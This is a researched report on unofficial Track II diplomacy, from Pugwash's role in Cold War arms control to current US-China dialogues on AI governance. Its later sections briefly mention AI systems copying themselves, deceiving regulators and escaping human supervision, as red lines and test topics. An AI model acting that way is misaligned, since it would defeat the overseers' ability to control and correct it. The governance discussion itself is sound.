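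Now suppose the analyst can also check the reassurance independently, perhaps against the country's purchases of specialised equipment. The check finds nothing suspicious, a result four times as likely if there is no programme as if there is one. Before the check, the odds that the delegate was right were 60 to 40, or 3 to 2. Multiplying by four gives odds of 12 to 2, or a probability of about 86%.

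$$\frac{0.6}{0.4}\times 4 = 6, \qquad \frac{6}{6+1}\approx 0.86$$

The check alone would have taken the analyst from 50% to 80%, so the delegate added only about six more points. The dialogue may still have been useful, because the delegate may have been the first to mention the equipment, which told the analyst what to check.

Founders Pledge suggests comparing what delegates say at different dialogues. If a second, equally reliable delegate independently gave the same reassurance, the analyst's belief before any check would rise from 60% to about 69%. But if one ministry had briefed both delegates to say the same thing, it would stay at 60%. Organisers who compare delegates' statements therefore need to ask who prepared the speakers as well as whether they agree.

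All these numbers are invented, and in practice the hardest to estimate is the 60% chance that a delegate would give a false reassurance. Repeated meetings can help, because an analyst who has known a delegate for years and checked some of the delegate's earlier claims has grounds for an estimate. The analyst may find that the delegate is less honest than expected, which the analyst's government should also want to know.

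### What researchers have measured

The broadest statistical evidence concerns mediation. *The effectiveness of tracks of diplomacy strategies in third-party interventions* (Böhmelt, 2010) compared official mediators, such as states and international organisations, with unofficial ones. Official mediation tended to work better than unofficial mediation because official mediators had more leverage and resources, but the two together could do better than either alone. Founders Pledge reports that the combination was 1.2 times as effective as official mediation alone. If that applied directly to the success rate, adding unofficial mediators to official mediation that succeeds in 40 of 100 attempts would raise the number of successes to 48.

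Conflicts that attract mediators may differ from those that don't, so Böhmelt used a Heckman selection model, which estimates how likely each conflict is to receive mediation and then uses that estimate to correct the comparison of results. The model does not by itself explain why some mediated conflicts attract both kinds of mediator. Parties that badly want a settlement may welcome everyone who offers to help, and would have been more likely to settle anyway. Böhmelt also studied third parties intervening in conflicts rather than experts from two rival powers discussing a technology, and Founders Pledge rightly calls this evidence weak.

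*Assessing transfer from track two diplomacy* (Çuhadar, 2009) examined four unofficial Israeli-Palestinian initiatives on water and Jerusalem. They influenced the process of the official negotiations more than the outcome. Çuhadar found one occasion on which an initiative affected the outcome. Its organisers had passed on their ideas effectively, the negotiators were open to outside information, and their leaders were willing to act. Transfer to the official negotiations was less effective when ideas and participants reached one side's negotiators more than the other's.

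Çuhadar and Dayton found that the most effective methods were direct, such as contacting official mediators or getting participants into the negotiations as advisers. An Israeli organisation that had run a dialogue on Jerusalem lobbied the American mediators before and during the Camp David summit of 2000, and the mediators tried some of its ideas in the talks. The organisation had achieved transfer, which is as much as an unofficial group can do, but the leaders did not reach an agreement.

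Researchers have also measured whether meetings change the people who attend them. *Long-Term Effects of Peace Workshops in Protracted Conflicts* (Malhotra and Liyanage, 2005) studied a four-day peace workshop in Sri Lanka, where the government and Tamil separatists had fought a civil war. A year later, participants still showed more empathy towards the other ethnic group than two comparison groups did, and they gave more money to help its poor children. Because the donations cost participants money, they are better evidence than a questionnaire alone, but they are still evidence about private attitudes. A randomised experiment at the University of Colombo was less encouraging. USIP reports that the reconciliation exercise tested there may do little to change attitudes linked to the risk of atrocities, and points to the short programme and possible selection bias.

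Many organisers appeal to a much larger literature on contact between groups, which began with research on racial prejudice. In 2006 the psychologists Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp combined several hundred studies and found that people with more contact tended to be less prejudiced. The mean correlation was r = −0.215, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect negative one. Contact therefore accounts for a little under 5% of the variation in prejudice (the square of the correlation). The better studies tended to find larger effects, so the relationship is probably real.

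Improved attitudes may not affect diplomacy. Two generals can like each other and still want the same island, and a scholar can lose her prejudices without changing her government's. Founders Pledge chose not to rest its case on this research. Rouhana adds that contact improves attitudes only under strict conditions, including equal status, common goals and support from both societies. He rejects the widespread assumption that any meeting between adversaries is better than none.

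A proper experiment on high-level dialogue would be very difficult. As Rouhana explains, researchers would have to choose participants at random, assign some of them to a group that never meets, and run the dialogue without telling the facilitators its purpose. Influential people would resent being experimental subjects, and publishing records would break the confidentiality they had been promised. He proposes experiments with students instead. For example, some students might spend two 90-minute sessions explaining each side's political needs while others trained in negotiation, and researchers could then compare how well each group reached agreements. The results would help organisers design better meetings, but they would not show whether ministers read the reports those meetings produce.

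### Meeting in person

Nearly every organiser and participant whom Founders Pledge interviewed insisted on meeting in person. They said the real progress happened in side conversations or "at the bar", and several recommended evening drinks to help people speak frankly. The interviewees travel to such meetings and often enjoy them, which may influence their opinions, and they offered no comparison with a series of video calls. But there are other reasons to think they are right. Video calls are easier to eavesdrop on, and they make it harder for two people to continue an argument privately after the session ends.

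Some participants speak frankly even though they all expect one another to report home. Founders Pledge's explanation is that formal sessions are easy to monitor, and delegates must be heard stating the official position there. Once a delegate has done so, she can talk over a drink and choose what to report.

A session usually costs between $100,000 and $300,000, which covers hotel and conference rooms for a week and briefings before and afterwards. Founders Pledge argues that even business-class flights and good hotels are justified, because senior people may not come without them and talk more easily when they are comfortable. It also considers dialogues good value compared with research projects and policy roundtables aimed at the same officials, though this is true only if the ideas from the dialogues reach those officials.

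One session is rarely enough. Kelman and Rouhana's group held five, which at these prices would cost between $500,000 and $1.5 million. Hass told Brookings that in seven years of talks with Chinese experts on AI, progress had been "very jagged", with meetings that seemed to achieve nothing followed by sudden advances. A funder who gives up after three fruitless meetings might miss a productive fourth, but the same reasoning could keep a useless dialogue going for years. Founders Pledge recommends funding dialogues for several years at a time, but has not yet settled how to hold organisers to account during that period.

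## Unofficial channels in earlier arms control

Most claims that Track II helped arms control are about the Pugwash network. It began in 1957, when 22 scientists from East and West met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, to discuss the danger of nuclear war. They attended as individuals and mostly talked off the record. British Pugwash (2025) says many people credit the conferences with laying the foundations for treaties on nuclear testing, missile defence, the spread of nuclear weapons, and biological and chemical weapons. In 1995 the network shared the Nobel Peace Prize with its co-founder, the physicist Joseph Rotblat.

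If Pugwash did help bring about arms control treaties, it did so very cheaply. Karnofsky (2019), in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, reports that the American branch put its needs in 1963 at $50,000, about $410,000 in 2019 prices, and in most years operated on roughly half that. But discussing a treaty is not evidence of having influenced it, and Christiansen and Simonen (2025), in a book on Pugwash, call its impact on world politics "modest". Judging between these views requires asking, for each treaty, what governments would have done without the scientists' involvement.

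### The test ban of 1963

By 1962 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been negotiating a nuclear test ban for four years. Each side could detect atmospheric explosions from outside the other's borders. Underground tests were harder to identify, because distant instruments recorded a tremor but often could not show whether a small bomb or an earthquake had caused it. The Americans wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors, and the Soviets called this spying. At a panel discussion reported by Bevard (1962), the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson explained that the Soviets had a military reason to object, because they saw their secrecy as making up for the American lead in missile numbers.

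Governments had already asked scientists to settle the technical question of how well instruments could identify underground tests. American and Soviet experts met officially in 1959 to discuss it, and according to Physics Today, they interpreted the data along national lines. The Americans kept stressing what a monitoring system would miss. This fits Burton's view that people who represent a government end up defending its position, whatever their training.

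At two Pugwash meetings in England in August and September 1962, American and Soviet scientists developed the idea of the "black box", an unmanned station with sealed recording instruments. A country would allow these stations on its own soil in areas prone to earthquakes. The Federation of American Scientists explained that international staff or the other side would control the equipment and collect the data. The Americans would get readings from close by that the Soviets could not secretly alter, and the Soviets would not have to accept resident foreigners.

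Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, and Glenn Seaborg, head of the Atomic Energy Commission, both credited Pugwash with a breakthrough, according to Founders Pledge. Both knew the negotiations from the inside, which gives their views some weight, but Wiesner was not quite neutral. *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (Evangelista, 2023) lists him in a Harvard-MIT seminar on arms control with Paul Doty and Henry Kissinger, who both attended the 1962 Pugwash meetings.

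The Soviet government soon offered to accept three black boxes on its territory. In December a British minister told Parliament that such stations could help detect tremors and sometimes identify them, but that some inspections would still be needed (Hansard, 1962). The US government agreed. The IAEA recounts that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to Kennedy the same month, saying he might accept two or three inspections a year. Khrushchev believed an American negotiator had named a figure in that range, but Kennedy replied that the negotiator had said eight to ten.

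The two sides then haggled over the number of inspections. In the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*, the Soviet diplomat Fedorenko argues that the American number could not have had any basis, since Washington had just halved it. The Americans eventually came down to seven inspections a year and the Soviets would not go above three, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*. They also disagreed over where to put the boxes. Arms Control Wonk's *Negotiating the Limited Test Ban Treaty* reports that Moscow wanted to put its own near Los Alamos, Hanford and Savannah River, all sites in the American nuclear weapons programme.

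In August 1963 the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union gave up on banning underground nuclear tests and signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty did not require inspectors or black boxes, the sealed automatic seismic stations proposed for detecting underground tests.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union would probably have signed much the same test ban treaty without Pugwash. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had proposed a ban on atmospheric tests without inspections in September 1961, a year before anyone at Pugwash discussed the sealed seismic boxes. Their governments put forward a fuller draft on 27 August 1962, during the first of that year's two Pugwash meetings, in Cambridge. The Cuban missile crisis that October gave Kennedy and Khrushchev a much stronger reason to sign a treaty.

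Founders Pledge makes the more limited claim that the boxes helped move stalled talks forward. That is plausible, because they may have made it easier for Khrushchev to accept inspections in principle. But the talks stalled again within weeks over how many inspections to allow, which no instrument could settle. The idea lasted longer, and in 1986 a private group of American scientists arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near the main Soviet test site.

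### Sketches on scratch paper

*Personal Notes on the "Pugwash" Conferences on Science & World Affairs* (Brennan, 1963) shows how an idea passes from one person to another, which conference reports rarely do. Brennan, an analyst at the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, wrote these notes on the 1962 meetings for a small circle of readers. He had brought two ideas to the meetings and tried them out on one Soviet participant after another.

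The first idea addressed the complaint that inspectors would be spies. Inspectors can count mobile missiles without helping anyone to hit them, provided their reports reach home late enough. If a missile travels by lorry at 30 kilometres an hour and an inspector's report takes ten hours to arrive, the missile could be 300 kilometres away by then, while a warhead aimed at its old position might destroy only what is within five kilometres.

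The second idea was to fit nuclear weapons with combination locks. Nikolai Talensky, a Soviet general, had remarked over lunch that a friend of his who commanded a division might fire his nuclear weapons without orders if he were about to lose a battle. Brennan asked him to imagine that only a distant headquarters had the combination. Talensky was not much interested, and neither were two senior Soviet scientists, one of whom had run the country's atomic energy committee.

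The physicist Lev Artsimovich studied the sketch of the lock for about half a minute and pointed out that the headquarters would become a very attractive target. On the second attempt, he also understood the scheme for delayed reports. He found it ingenious but not very important, and put both sketches in his pocket.

Brennan was sure that Artsimovich would take these thoughts home. Whether anyone there acted on them is unknown, and most accounts of Track II leave the same question unanswered. The notes also show how much depended on one guest, since the other three Soviet participants who heard about the locks had nothing useful to say.

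*Pugwash 1962* (Dyson, 1962) reports that everyone who attended both meetings found the small one in Cambridge much more useful than the large one in London. Yet Brennan had his best conversation with Artsimovich during the London meeting, so a large conference can still be worth attending if two people leave the sessions to talk privately.

### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972

Anti-ballistic missiles shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. In the early 1960s, some American scientists came to believe that such defences would make nuclear war more likely.

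Suppose two rivals have 1,000 missiles each, and a surprise attack by either would destroy 850 of the other's. The victim could still fire back 150, enough to ruin the attacker's cities, so neither dares to attack. If each then built a defence around its cities that could stop 200 missiles, the attacker could stop all 150 of the victim's remaining missiles, so in a crisis each country would have a reason to fire first.

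The defences would also drive an arms race. To be sure of landing 150 missiles after an attack, a country would now need 350 to survive it. If 15% survived, as before, it would have to own about 2,330:

$$\frac{150+200}{0.15}\approx 2{,}330$$

Its rival would then want more missiles to destroy these on the ground, and more interceptors to stop the survivors.

Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces*, argues that networks of scientists and physicians carried ideas like this one into Soviet policy, while acknowledging that many observers think their influence was negligible. A later case study, by Rani, in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, tests his account of the ABM Treaty, which depends on four steps:

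1. American scientists came to think missile defences dangerous.
2. They persuaded influential Soviet scientists.
3. Those scientists told the Soviet leaders.
4. The leaders agreed to limits because of what they had heard.

There is little doubt about the first step, and there is good evidence for the second in the case of at least one important man, Mikhail Millionshchikov, a physicist who led the Soviet Pugwash group. He defended anti-ballistic missiles at a conference in Udaipur, India, in January 1964, but British Pugwash says he later recorded that he had privately changed his mind that same year. Two Americans who met him before and after the change attributed it to informal meetings in between.

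He might have been persuaded anyway by reading American journals, as a few independent-minded Soviet citizens were. But the articles in those journals were written in terms of American interests. In person, an American could explain why limits would be good for the Soviet Union, and a sceptical listener could judge whether he meant it. Soviet strategy at the time was to strike first if an American attack seemed imminent, so a warning against giving anyone a reason to strike first would have been unfamiliar.

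The evidence for the third step mostly shows that scientists had opportunities to reach Soviet leaders. Scientists at Pugwash had personal and institutional ties to Leonid Brezhnev, Khrushchev's successor, and to the few other men who decided on arms control. In 1967 a leading Soviet scientist and a military official disagreed about missile defences in front of foreigners at a conference, and the leadership noticed. Soviet officials sat in on a smaller Soviet-American meeting that December. Evangelista also thinks a KGB agent who attended Pugwash could have reported directly to the leadership.

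Almost no records show a scientist making the case to a leader. Evangelista gained access to three important Moscow archives, but the Soviet files contained less than one might hope, according to notes on an interview with him in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*. In a 1972 report, Millionshchikov traced six agreements, including the test ban and the ABM Treaty, to Pugwash proposals. But he was trying to persuade the government to keep supporting Pugwash, as Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019) point out in *Article Review Forum No. 852*.

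British Pugwash stresses that Millionshchikov's first public statement against missile defences, at Sochi in 1969, came a month before official arms talks opened. But the Soviet government had already agreed to hold those talks, so he may have been following policy rather than leading it.

For the fourth step, Rani considers two explanations about equally likely. The first is that Soviet technical advisers had all concluded that missile defences would not work. The leaders would then have given up almost nothing by accepting limits and gained the arms agreement they wanted, so they would have signed regardless of what the scientists thought. The second, which is Evangelista's view, is that some advisers were still hopeful and the leaders needed a strategic reason to give up the technology.

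Even in that case, the reason could have come from American officials. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, put it to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in June 1967, and Kosygin rejected it. His rejection makes it more plausible, but does not prove, that the leaders had to hear the reason from people they trusted. Combining a guess of 60% for that with Rani's even odds gives a 30% chance (0.5 × 0.6) that the scientists made the difference.

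Officials negotiated the treaty's terms, with help from a secret channel between Kissinger and the Soviet ambassador, so Pugwash cannot be credited with producing it. Rani still counts the case as a big win for Track II, and a donor might be delighted with a 30% chance of changing a superpower's position for so little money.

The case also does not support the idea that unofficial dialogue produces new policies, because the Americans had worked out their argument before they arrived. The two governments did not use Pugwash to tell each other about their defence plans either.

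The treaty allowed each country two defended sites, later reduced to one, and lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. Rani doubts that it did much directly to slow the arms race, since the Soviet stockpile kept growing and neither country was about to build a large defence. It probably helped mainly by making later agreements easier to negotiate.

### Persuading a centralised state

In a dictatorship, winning over the top leader can be enough, but someone has to reach him first. Evangelista argues that Soviet leaders respected scientists and gave them privileged access, whereas American scientists had to compete with many other groups for attention. Founders Pledge adds that when the American delegates understood the dangers well but had little political influence, their Soviet colleagues might know less but could get their leaders to listen.

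This happened again in the 1980s, after President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for missile defences in space. Soviet scientists advised their government not to copy it and to rely on much cheaper countermeasures, according to Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War*. Karnofsky reports that Mikhail Gorbachev later told Rotblat that Pugwash scientists had been crucial in shaping his views against nuclear weapons. Gorbachev may have said this partly out of politeness, but some of his advisers had taken part in Pugwash.

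American critics had long called Pugwash a Communist front. They had some grounds for suspicion, because the Soviet government chose and watched the Soviet delegates and at first hoped to use the conferences for propaganda. In the ABM case, however, it was American scientists who influenced Soviet ones. Soviet hardliners complained that Pugwash served Western imperialism.

In 1985, Jeremy Stone of the Federation of American Scientists told an audience in Moscow that if both countries began cutting their offensive missiles, American political support for Reagan's missile defence plan would disappear. No American official could have advised the Soviets on how to defeat the president's own programme. Stone wanted disarmament and may well have been right about the politics, but a supporter of Reagan could reasonably have said that Stone was helping the Soviets.

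Centralised power also has a drawback for scientists with good access to leaders. A leader who can overrule the generals on the advice of a few physicists can just as easily start a large weapons programme without telling those physicists.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

Founders Pledge suggests that more exchanges between experts might have shown the Soviet Union that American research was defensive, and so kept it from breaking the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention.

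However, experts had been meeting since 1959, when Pugwash started its workshops on chemical and biological warfare. Its July 1965 newsletter lists papers on biological warfare from its Venice conference (Pugwash, 1965), and British Pugwash credits the network with a part in the convention itself. If contact could have prevented the breach, it would have had to be of a different kind, probably with the people who ran the weapons programme, and Moscow had good reason to keep them at home.

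A visit to Fort Detrick by Soviet biological weapons scientists, had both governments allowed it, might have helped if fear was driving the Soviet programme. But Ken Alibek, the defector who described that fear, wrote that his colleagues had no doubt about American offensive work, even though Soviet intelligence might find no concrete evidence of it. A tour would probably not have changed their minds, since the Americans could have hidden the real laboratories. And if Soviet leaders simply wanted an advantage over a country that had given up its own weapons, reassurance would have encouraged them.

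Contact with experts even helped the Soviet government to hide its biological weapons programme for a time. In 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and in 1988 Soviet doctors repeated this explanation to scientists in the United States. Meselson, who had described Soviet secrecy in 1962, thought it plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he led a team to the city, where they found that most of the victims had been downwind of a military laboratory on the same day.

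*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts how defectors eventually exposed the programme. Scientists can share what they know at conferences, but these exchanges could not make up for the convention's lack of inspectors.

### Voluntary rules for cyber operations

Since 2004 the United Nations has convened several Groups of Governmental Experts on cyber operations and the security of information technology. Governments choose the members, who in practice negotiate for them, so these groups are closer to Track I than to Pugwash, although their reports are only recommendations.

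In a 2015 report, experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on 11 voluntary norms. One was that states should not damage another country's critical infrastructure, such as its power supply. The General Assembly called on all members to be guided by the report. That December, hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 people in Ukraine, and American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. The next group of experts failed to agree on a report in 2017, but a later group reaffirmed the norms in 2021.

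Other governments could cite the norms as an agreed standard when they condemned such attacks, but states remained free to ignore them. American and Chinese think tanks had also been discussing cyber security unofficially since 2009. In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping made the clearest promise between the two countries, agreeing that neither government would steal trade secrets for its companies. The US government had been threatening sanctions just before, which think tanks could not do.

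### How far AI resembles these cases

Wasil and colleagues compared five international arrangements on technologies with both civilian and military uses, covering nuclear energy, nuclear arsenals, chemical weapons, biological weapons and exports. They concluded that an agreement on AI would probably need a reliable way to check compliance. But inspections can expose secrets. The United States rejected one proposed method for verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention partly to protect companies' proprietary information. An inspector in an AI data centre might likewise learn how a company trains its models.

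The black boxes and Brennan's delayed reports were both attempts to solve this problem by letting an inspector learn one fact and very little else. For AI, a comparable device might record how much computing a data centre does without revealing what it computes. Scientists working unofficially are well suited to this work because they can design and criticise a device together without committing anyone to install it. Governments could still disagree over the number of inspections, as they did in 1963.

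AI has no obvious equivalent of the 1963 partial test ban. The negotiators could leave out underground tests, which were hard to verify, and still ban most of what frightened the public, because countries could detect each other's tests in the atmosphere. Countries cannot detect dangerous AI work inside a data centre in the same way.

The greatest difference between earlier arms control and AI may be in what leaders think of the technology. Soviet leaders were probably losing faith in missile defences when they agreed to limit them, and the United States had renounced biological weapons before it signed the convention. Scientists were arguing against weapons that many officials already thought useless or impractical. Hardly anyone in Washington or Beijing thinks this about AI. Unofficial experts will probably have more success arguing against uses of AI that the armed forces distrust, such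 as letting a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons.

Evangelista points out other differences between the Soviet Union and China. The Soviet economy was smaller than the American one and in relative decline from the 1970s, so arms control offered welcome savings. China's economy has been growing relative to America's. When Pugwash began, Soviet and American scientists had almost no other way to discuss nuclear weapons. Chinese and American researchers have many more contacts, so one more meeting adds less. Evangelista leaves open whether any Chinese scientists have the access to leaders that Millionshchikov's circle had, and whether those leaders, if persuaded, could overrule their security services.

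AI also changes much faster than missiles did. Wasil and colleagues warn that an AI agreement would need technical experts who could keep its rules up to date. The ABM Treaty was signed in 1972, eight years after the Udaipur conference, and missiles were still recognisably the kind of weapon that the scientists had discussed. Eight years before December 2026, OpenAI had not yet released GPT-2, an early language model that struggled to stay coherent for a page. If advice from a dialogue on AI took as long to reach governments, it would concern systems that nobody used any more.

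## Unofficial dialogues on AI

Organisers of unofficial dialogues on AI try to keep up with the technology by meeting often. Brookings and Tsinghua held 14 rounds of their dialogue between October 2019 and June 2026, about one every six months, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Each side has published research reports from the project and three reports on terminology. The June 2026 volume is a set of essays in which five Chinese scholars draw on the meetings, rather than a joint account of them.

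### Who meets, and what they publish

Scientists from China and Western countries meet in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) describes two of the group's statements. One, from Ditchley in England, called for coordinated global action on AI risks. The other, from Beijing, set red lines that AI systems should not cross, such as copying themselves autonomously or deceiving regulators. Applying such a list is harder than signing it, because a developer must decide, for instance, whether a model that copies itself inside a closed test has crossed a red line.

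INHR, a non-profit with a Geneva office, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, run a dialogue mainly about the safety of military AI. Retired generals, diplomats, specialists and business people attend from 13 countries, including Russia and India. This is almost certainly the dialogue that Shanahan joined in Thailand in May 2024, because its members met there that month to start work on AI and biology.

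The organisers published 20 proposals from that work as INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025). Under the proposals, governments would set standards for testing powerful models before release, screen orders for synthetic DNA and name an official contact for other governments. Fourteen organisations endorsed the proposals, including four based wholly or partly in China. CNAS helped draft them but does not give institutional endorsements. One proposal was that governments consider limiting open access to the weights, or parameters, of some models trained on sensitive biological data. Chinese support for this is interesting because Chinese companies offer many of their models for free download, though the proposal does not recommend the limits themselves.

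Founders Pledge paid for the INHR dialogue, so it and the Brookings dialogue depend partly on the same donor.

NTI holds separate talks on biology with the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA). The two organisations brought experts together in Beijing in November 2025, according to NTI. Three months later they issued a *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation* (NTI and CACDA, 2026), which urges countries to cooperate in stopping malicious actors from misusing modern biology.

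Business people play a larger part in a dialogue on the digital economy that the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American non-profit group, runs with the China-U.S. Green Fund. Its eighth round took place in Beijing in late October 2025. The sessions were off the record, but the National Committee's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) lists all 24 delegates and the points they agreed on. Dennis Blair, a retired admiral and former director of national intelligence, led the eight Americans.

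The delegates proposed that neither country launch cyberattacks on the other's AI data centres. They also wanted leading AI companies and safety experts to hold regular talks on loss of control, which would continue regardless of other disputes between the two governments. They thought compatible testing methods were a more realistic aim than uniform standards.

Serving officials attended the third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue, held in Beijing on 25 August 2026. Representatives of Chinese government agencies, local authorities and think tanks met Americans from the Asia Society and elsewhere, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026). The agenda covered political trust and trade as well as AI, which probably left little time for technical questions.

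The most secretive of these meetings took place in Geneva in July and October 2023. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere, which all built advanced models, sent people to discuss the dangers of AI with Chinese experts. The governments knew, but the public found out only in January 2024, from a Financial Times report that Il Sole 24 Ore summarises in *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*. The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua and state-backed institutions. Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'* reports that ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not attend. It is unclear whether China gained anything from this uneven attendance, because what the North American participants told the Chinese experts has not become public.

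Chinese companies have since played some part in unofficial talks. Tsinghua CISS's podcast *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026) included a director from Alibaba's research institute among guests with long experience of Track II.

### The organisers' choices

In *International AI safety dialogues*, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) give organisers detailed advice. They drew it from Pugwash, the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering, a series of workshops on AI ethics, handbooks on Track II and their own knowledge of AI governance. They acknowledge having little experience of AI safety dialogues, and nobody has tested most of the advice in such dialogues.

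One choice is whether to publish a statement. It could help if each country would take a precaution only when it expected the other to do the same. Suppose a costly safety test is worth 3 points to a country if both countries run it, but a country that runs it alone loses 2. Not running it brings 0. If a country thinks there is a probability *p* that the other will run the test, it should do so when

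$$3p-2(1-p)>0, \qquad p>0.4$$

A joint statement by respected experts might raise each country's estimate from 30% to 50%. Because the statement is public, each country also knows that the other has seen it, whereas a private agreement reaches only the participants and the people they brief. But the experts who sign a statement usually don't control the companies or ministries that would have to act on it, so a cautious government might leave its estimate at 30%. Drafting a statement can also turn a discussion into a negotiation over wording, and Guest and colleagues want participants to work on problems together instead of bargaining.

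Organisers usually let participants repeat what they heard but not identify who said it. Privacy allows people to speak bluntly, though bluntness does not always help. An American told DefenseScoop that a Chinese participant in one discussion of acceptable error rates for weapons proposed a safety level of 75%. When the Americans objected to a 25% risk of an accident, he replied, possibly as a joke, "One dead American?"

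Keeping the guest list private protects participants from attacks at home. President Lyndon Johnson's administration avoided Pugwash because it feared critics would accuse it of dealing with Communist stooges. But a secret list deprives participants of public credit, and outsiders may trust the results less. Paul Berg, the main organiser at Asilomar, thought inviting journalists had made the conference's recommendations more legitimate. Guest and colleagues suggest naming some participants and do not think organisers could or should hide the list from governments.

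Regular members can build strong relationships, while newcomers bring contacts that the others lack. Some people also attend more than one dialogue. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, for example, takes part in the Brookings talks and was a delegate to the digital economy dialogue. She can carry useful ideas from one to the other, but an American who hears her opinion at both should not treat it as two independent views.

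Guest and colleagues favour inviting people from other countries, partly because a meeting that includes Indians and Norwegians looks less like a contest between Washington and Beijing. Americans may also find it easier to defend having attended such a meeting. But Americans and Chinese may be less frank about their disputes with each other in front of other participants.

They also recommend funding dialogues through donors who are not associated with a political party or a strong position on China. Pugwash lost credibility in the United States because much of its funding came from Cyrus Eaton, an industrialist whom many Americans considered sympathetic to communism.

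One view is that dialogues on loss of control should preferably have mainly technical participants. Engineers can work on a question that has a right answer, and may then find it easier to cooperate on politics. But former officials are better judges of what a government might accept, and engineers at leading companies know what a rival would most like to learn.

### What participants can safely discuss

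A conversation about safety can help a rival build more powerful AI, or reveal how capable a country's systems are when its government wants to keep that secret. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) sorts possible subjects by these two dangers. The table gives examples from its list.

| Subject | Safer to discuss | Riskier to discuss |
|---|---|---|
| Company practices | Lessons from outside audits | Which new dangers a company has begun testing for |
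| National rules | Whether to have one AI regulator or several | Which risks are most urgent, judging by unreleased models |
| International rules | Red lines and possible new institutions | Secret evidence about what AI will soon be able to do |
| Keeping AI from third countries | When researchers should withhold results | How a company protects its model weights |
| Safety methods | Detecting unusual behaviour by a model | Better ways to use human feedback in training |
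| Testing | Whether a model can evade human control | Whether a model can help someone build a weapon |

A participant can reveal a capability without giving technical details. Suppose an engineer mentions that her company now checks whether its models can help design a virus. Her listeners may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that the models are close to having that ability. Even the amount of time a delegation spends discussing cyberattacks could suggest that its country has seen AI improve at them.

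Testers find out whether a model has a dangerous ability by trying to bring it out through carefully written requests or extra training. Good instructions for testing whether a model can help to build a biological weapon are therefore also instructions for getting that help. For this reason, Guest and Williams would rather share tests of whether a model can escape supervision, for example by copying itself to a server that its developer doesn't control. A rival could hardly use that ability as a weapon.

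They admit that research on such tests may also help developers build better agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. This drawback has grown since 2024 because agents have become an important commercial product.

They recommend safety methods that do little to make a model more useful, such as training models not to seek power and studying how AI systems interact. Interactions between simpler programs already caused problems in the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. Filters against misuse need more care, since the United States and China disagree about what misuse is. Chinese rules require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", so an American method for blocking requests for weapons could also help a Chinese company block political criticism.

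It is less clear that revealing capabilities would speed up a race. A rival that learns it is behind may cut corners to catch up, but one that had overestimated its opponent may relax. Guest and Williams cite two formal models. In the older model, more disclosure makes a race more dangerous, while in the newer one this happens only when a small lead greatly improves a country's chance of getting the technology first. They conclude that national security is a stronger reason for caution than fear of a race.

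The main weakness of Guest and Williams's classification is that almost everything in the safer column is safe only if participants stick to public information. Organisers can choose the topic, but they have to rely on participants to keep to that limit. Guest and Williams also accept that some of these discussions would be more productive if people could talk about unreleased models. If a dialogue follows the advice strictly, its main value may be what participants learn about each other's opinions, because they could read the technical material without attending.

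Guest and Williams deliberately leave out espionage against attendees and don't say how much risk a useful discussion would justify.

### The search for common ground

Siddiqui and colleagues looked for promising subjects in what the two countries had already written. They read 44 documents from governments, companies and legal scholars, 30 Chinese and 14 American, in the original languages. They left out international declarations because they wanted to see what each country told its own people. They then sorted 430 passages by risk and by method of governance and judged how far the two countries agreed on each.

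The two countries agreed strongly on the risks of unreliable systems and of users not knowing enough about the AI they are dealing with. Both also favoured consulting companies and outside experts, and using AI to improve safety. Agreement was moderate on dangerous capabilities and how to test for them, and weak on privacy, legal liability and disclosure rules for companies.

The countries thus agreed most on matters that hardly anyone would oppose. Their underlying ideas about dangerous capabilities could differ widely. American documents addressed whether AI would make it easier to build a chemical weapon. A Chinese state-linked institute listed hazardous chemicals under illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. A Chinese safety standard mentioned chemical and biological weapons in one 2024 draft but not in a later one.

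Siddiqui and colleagues did not formally measure whether different readers would sort the passages in the same way. The American evidence is also out of date. About 85% of the American passages came from the executive branch, many from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump has since rescinded. Siddiqui works for the Safe AI Forum, the organisation behind IDAIS, and so has a professional interest in finding topics for dialogue.

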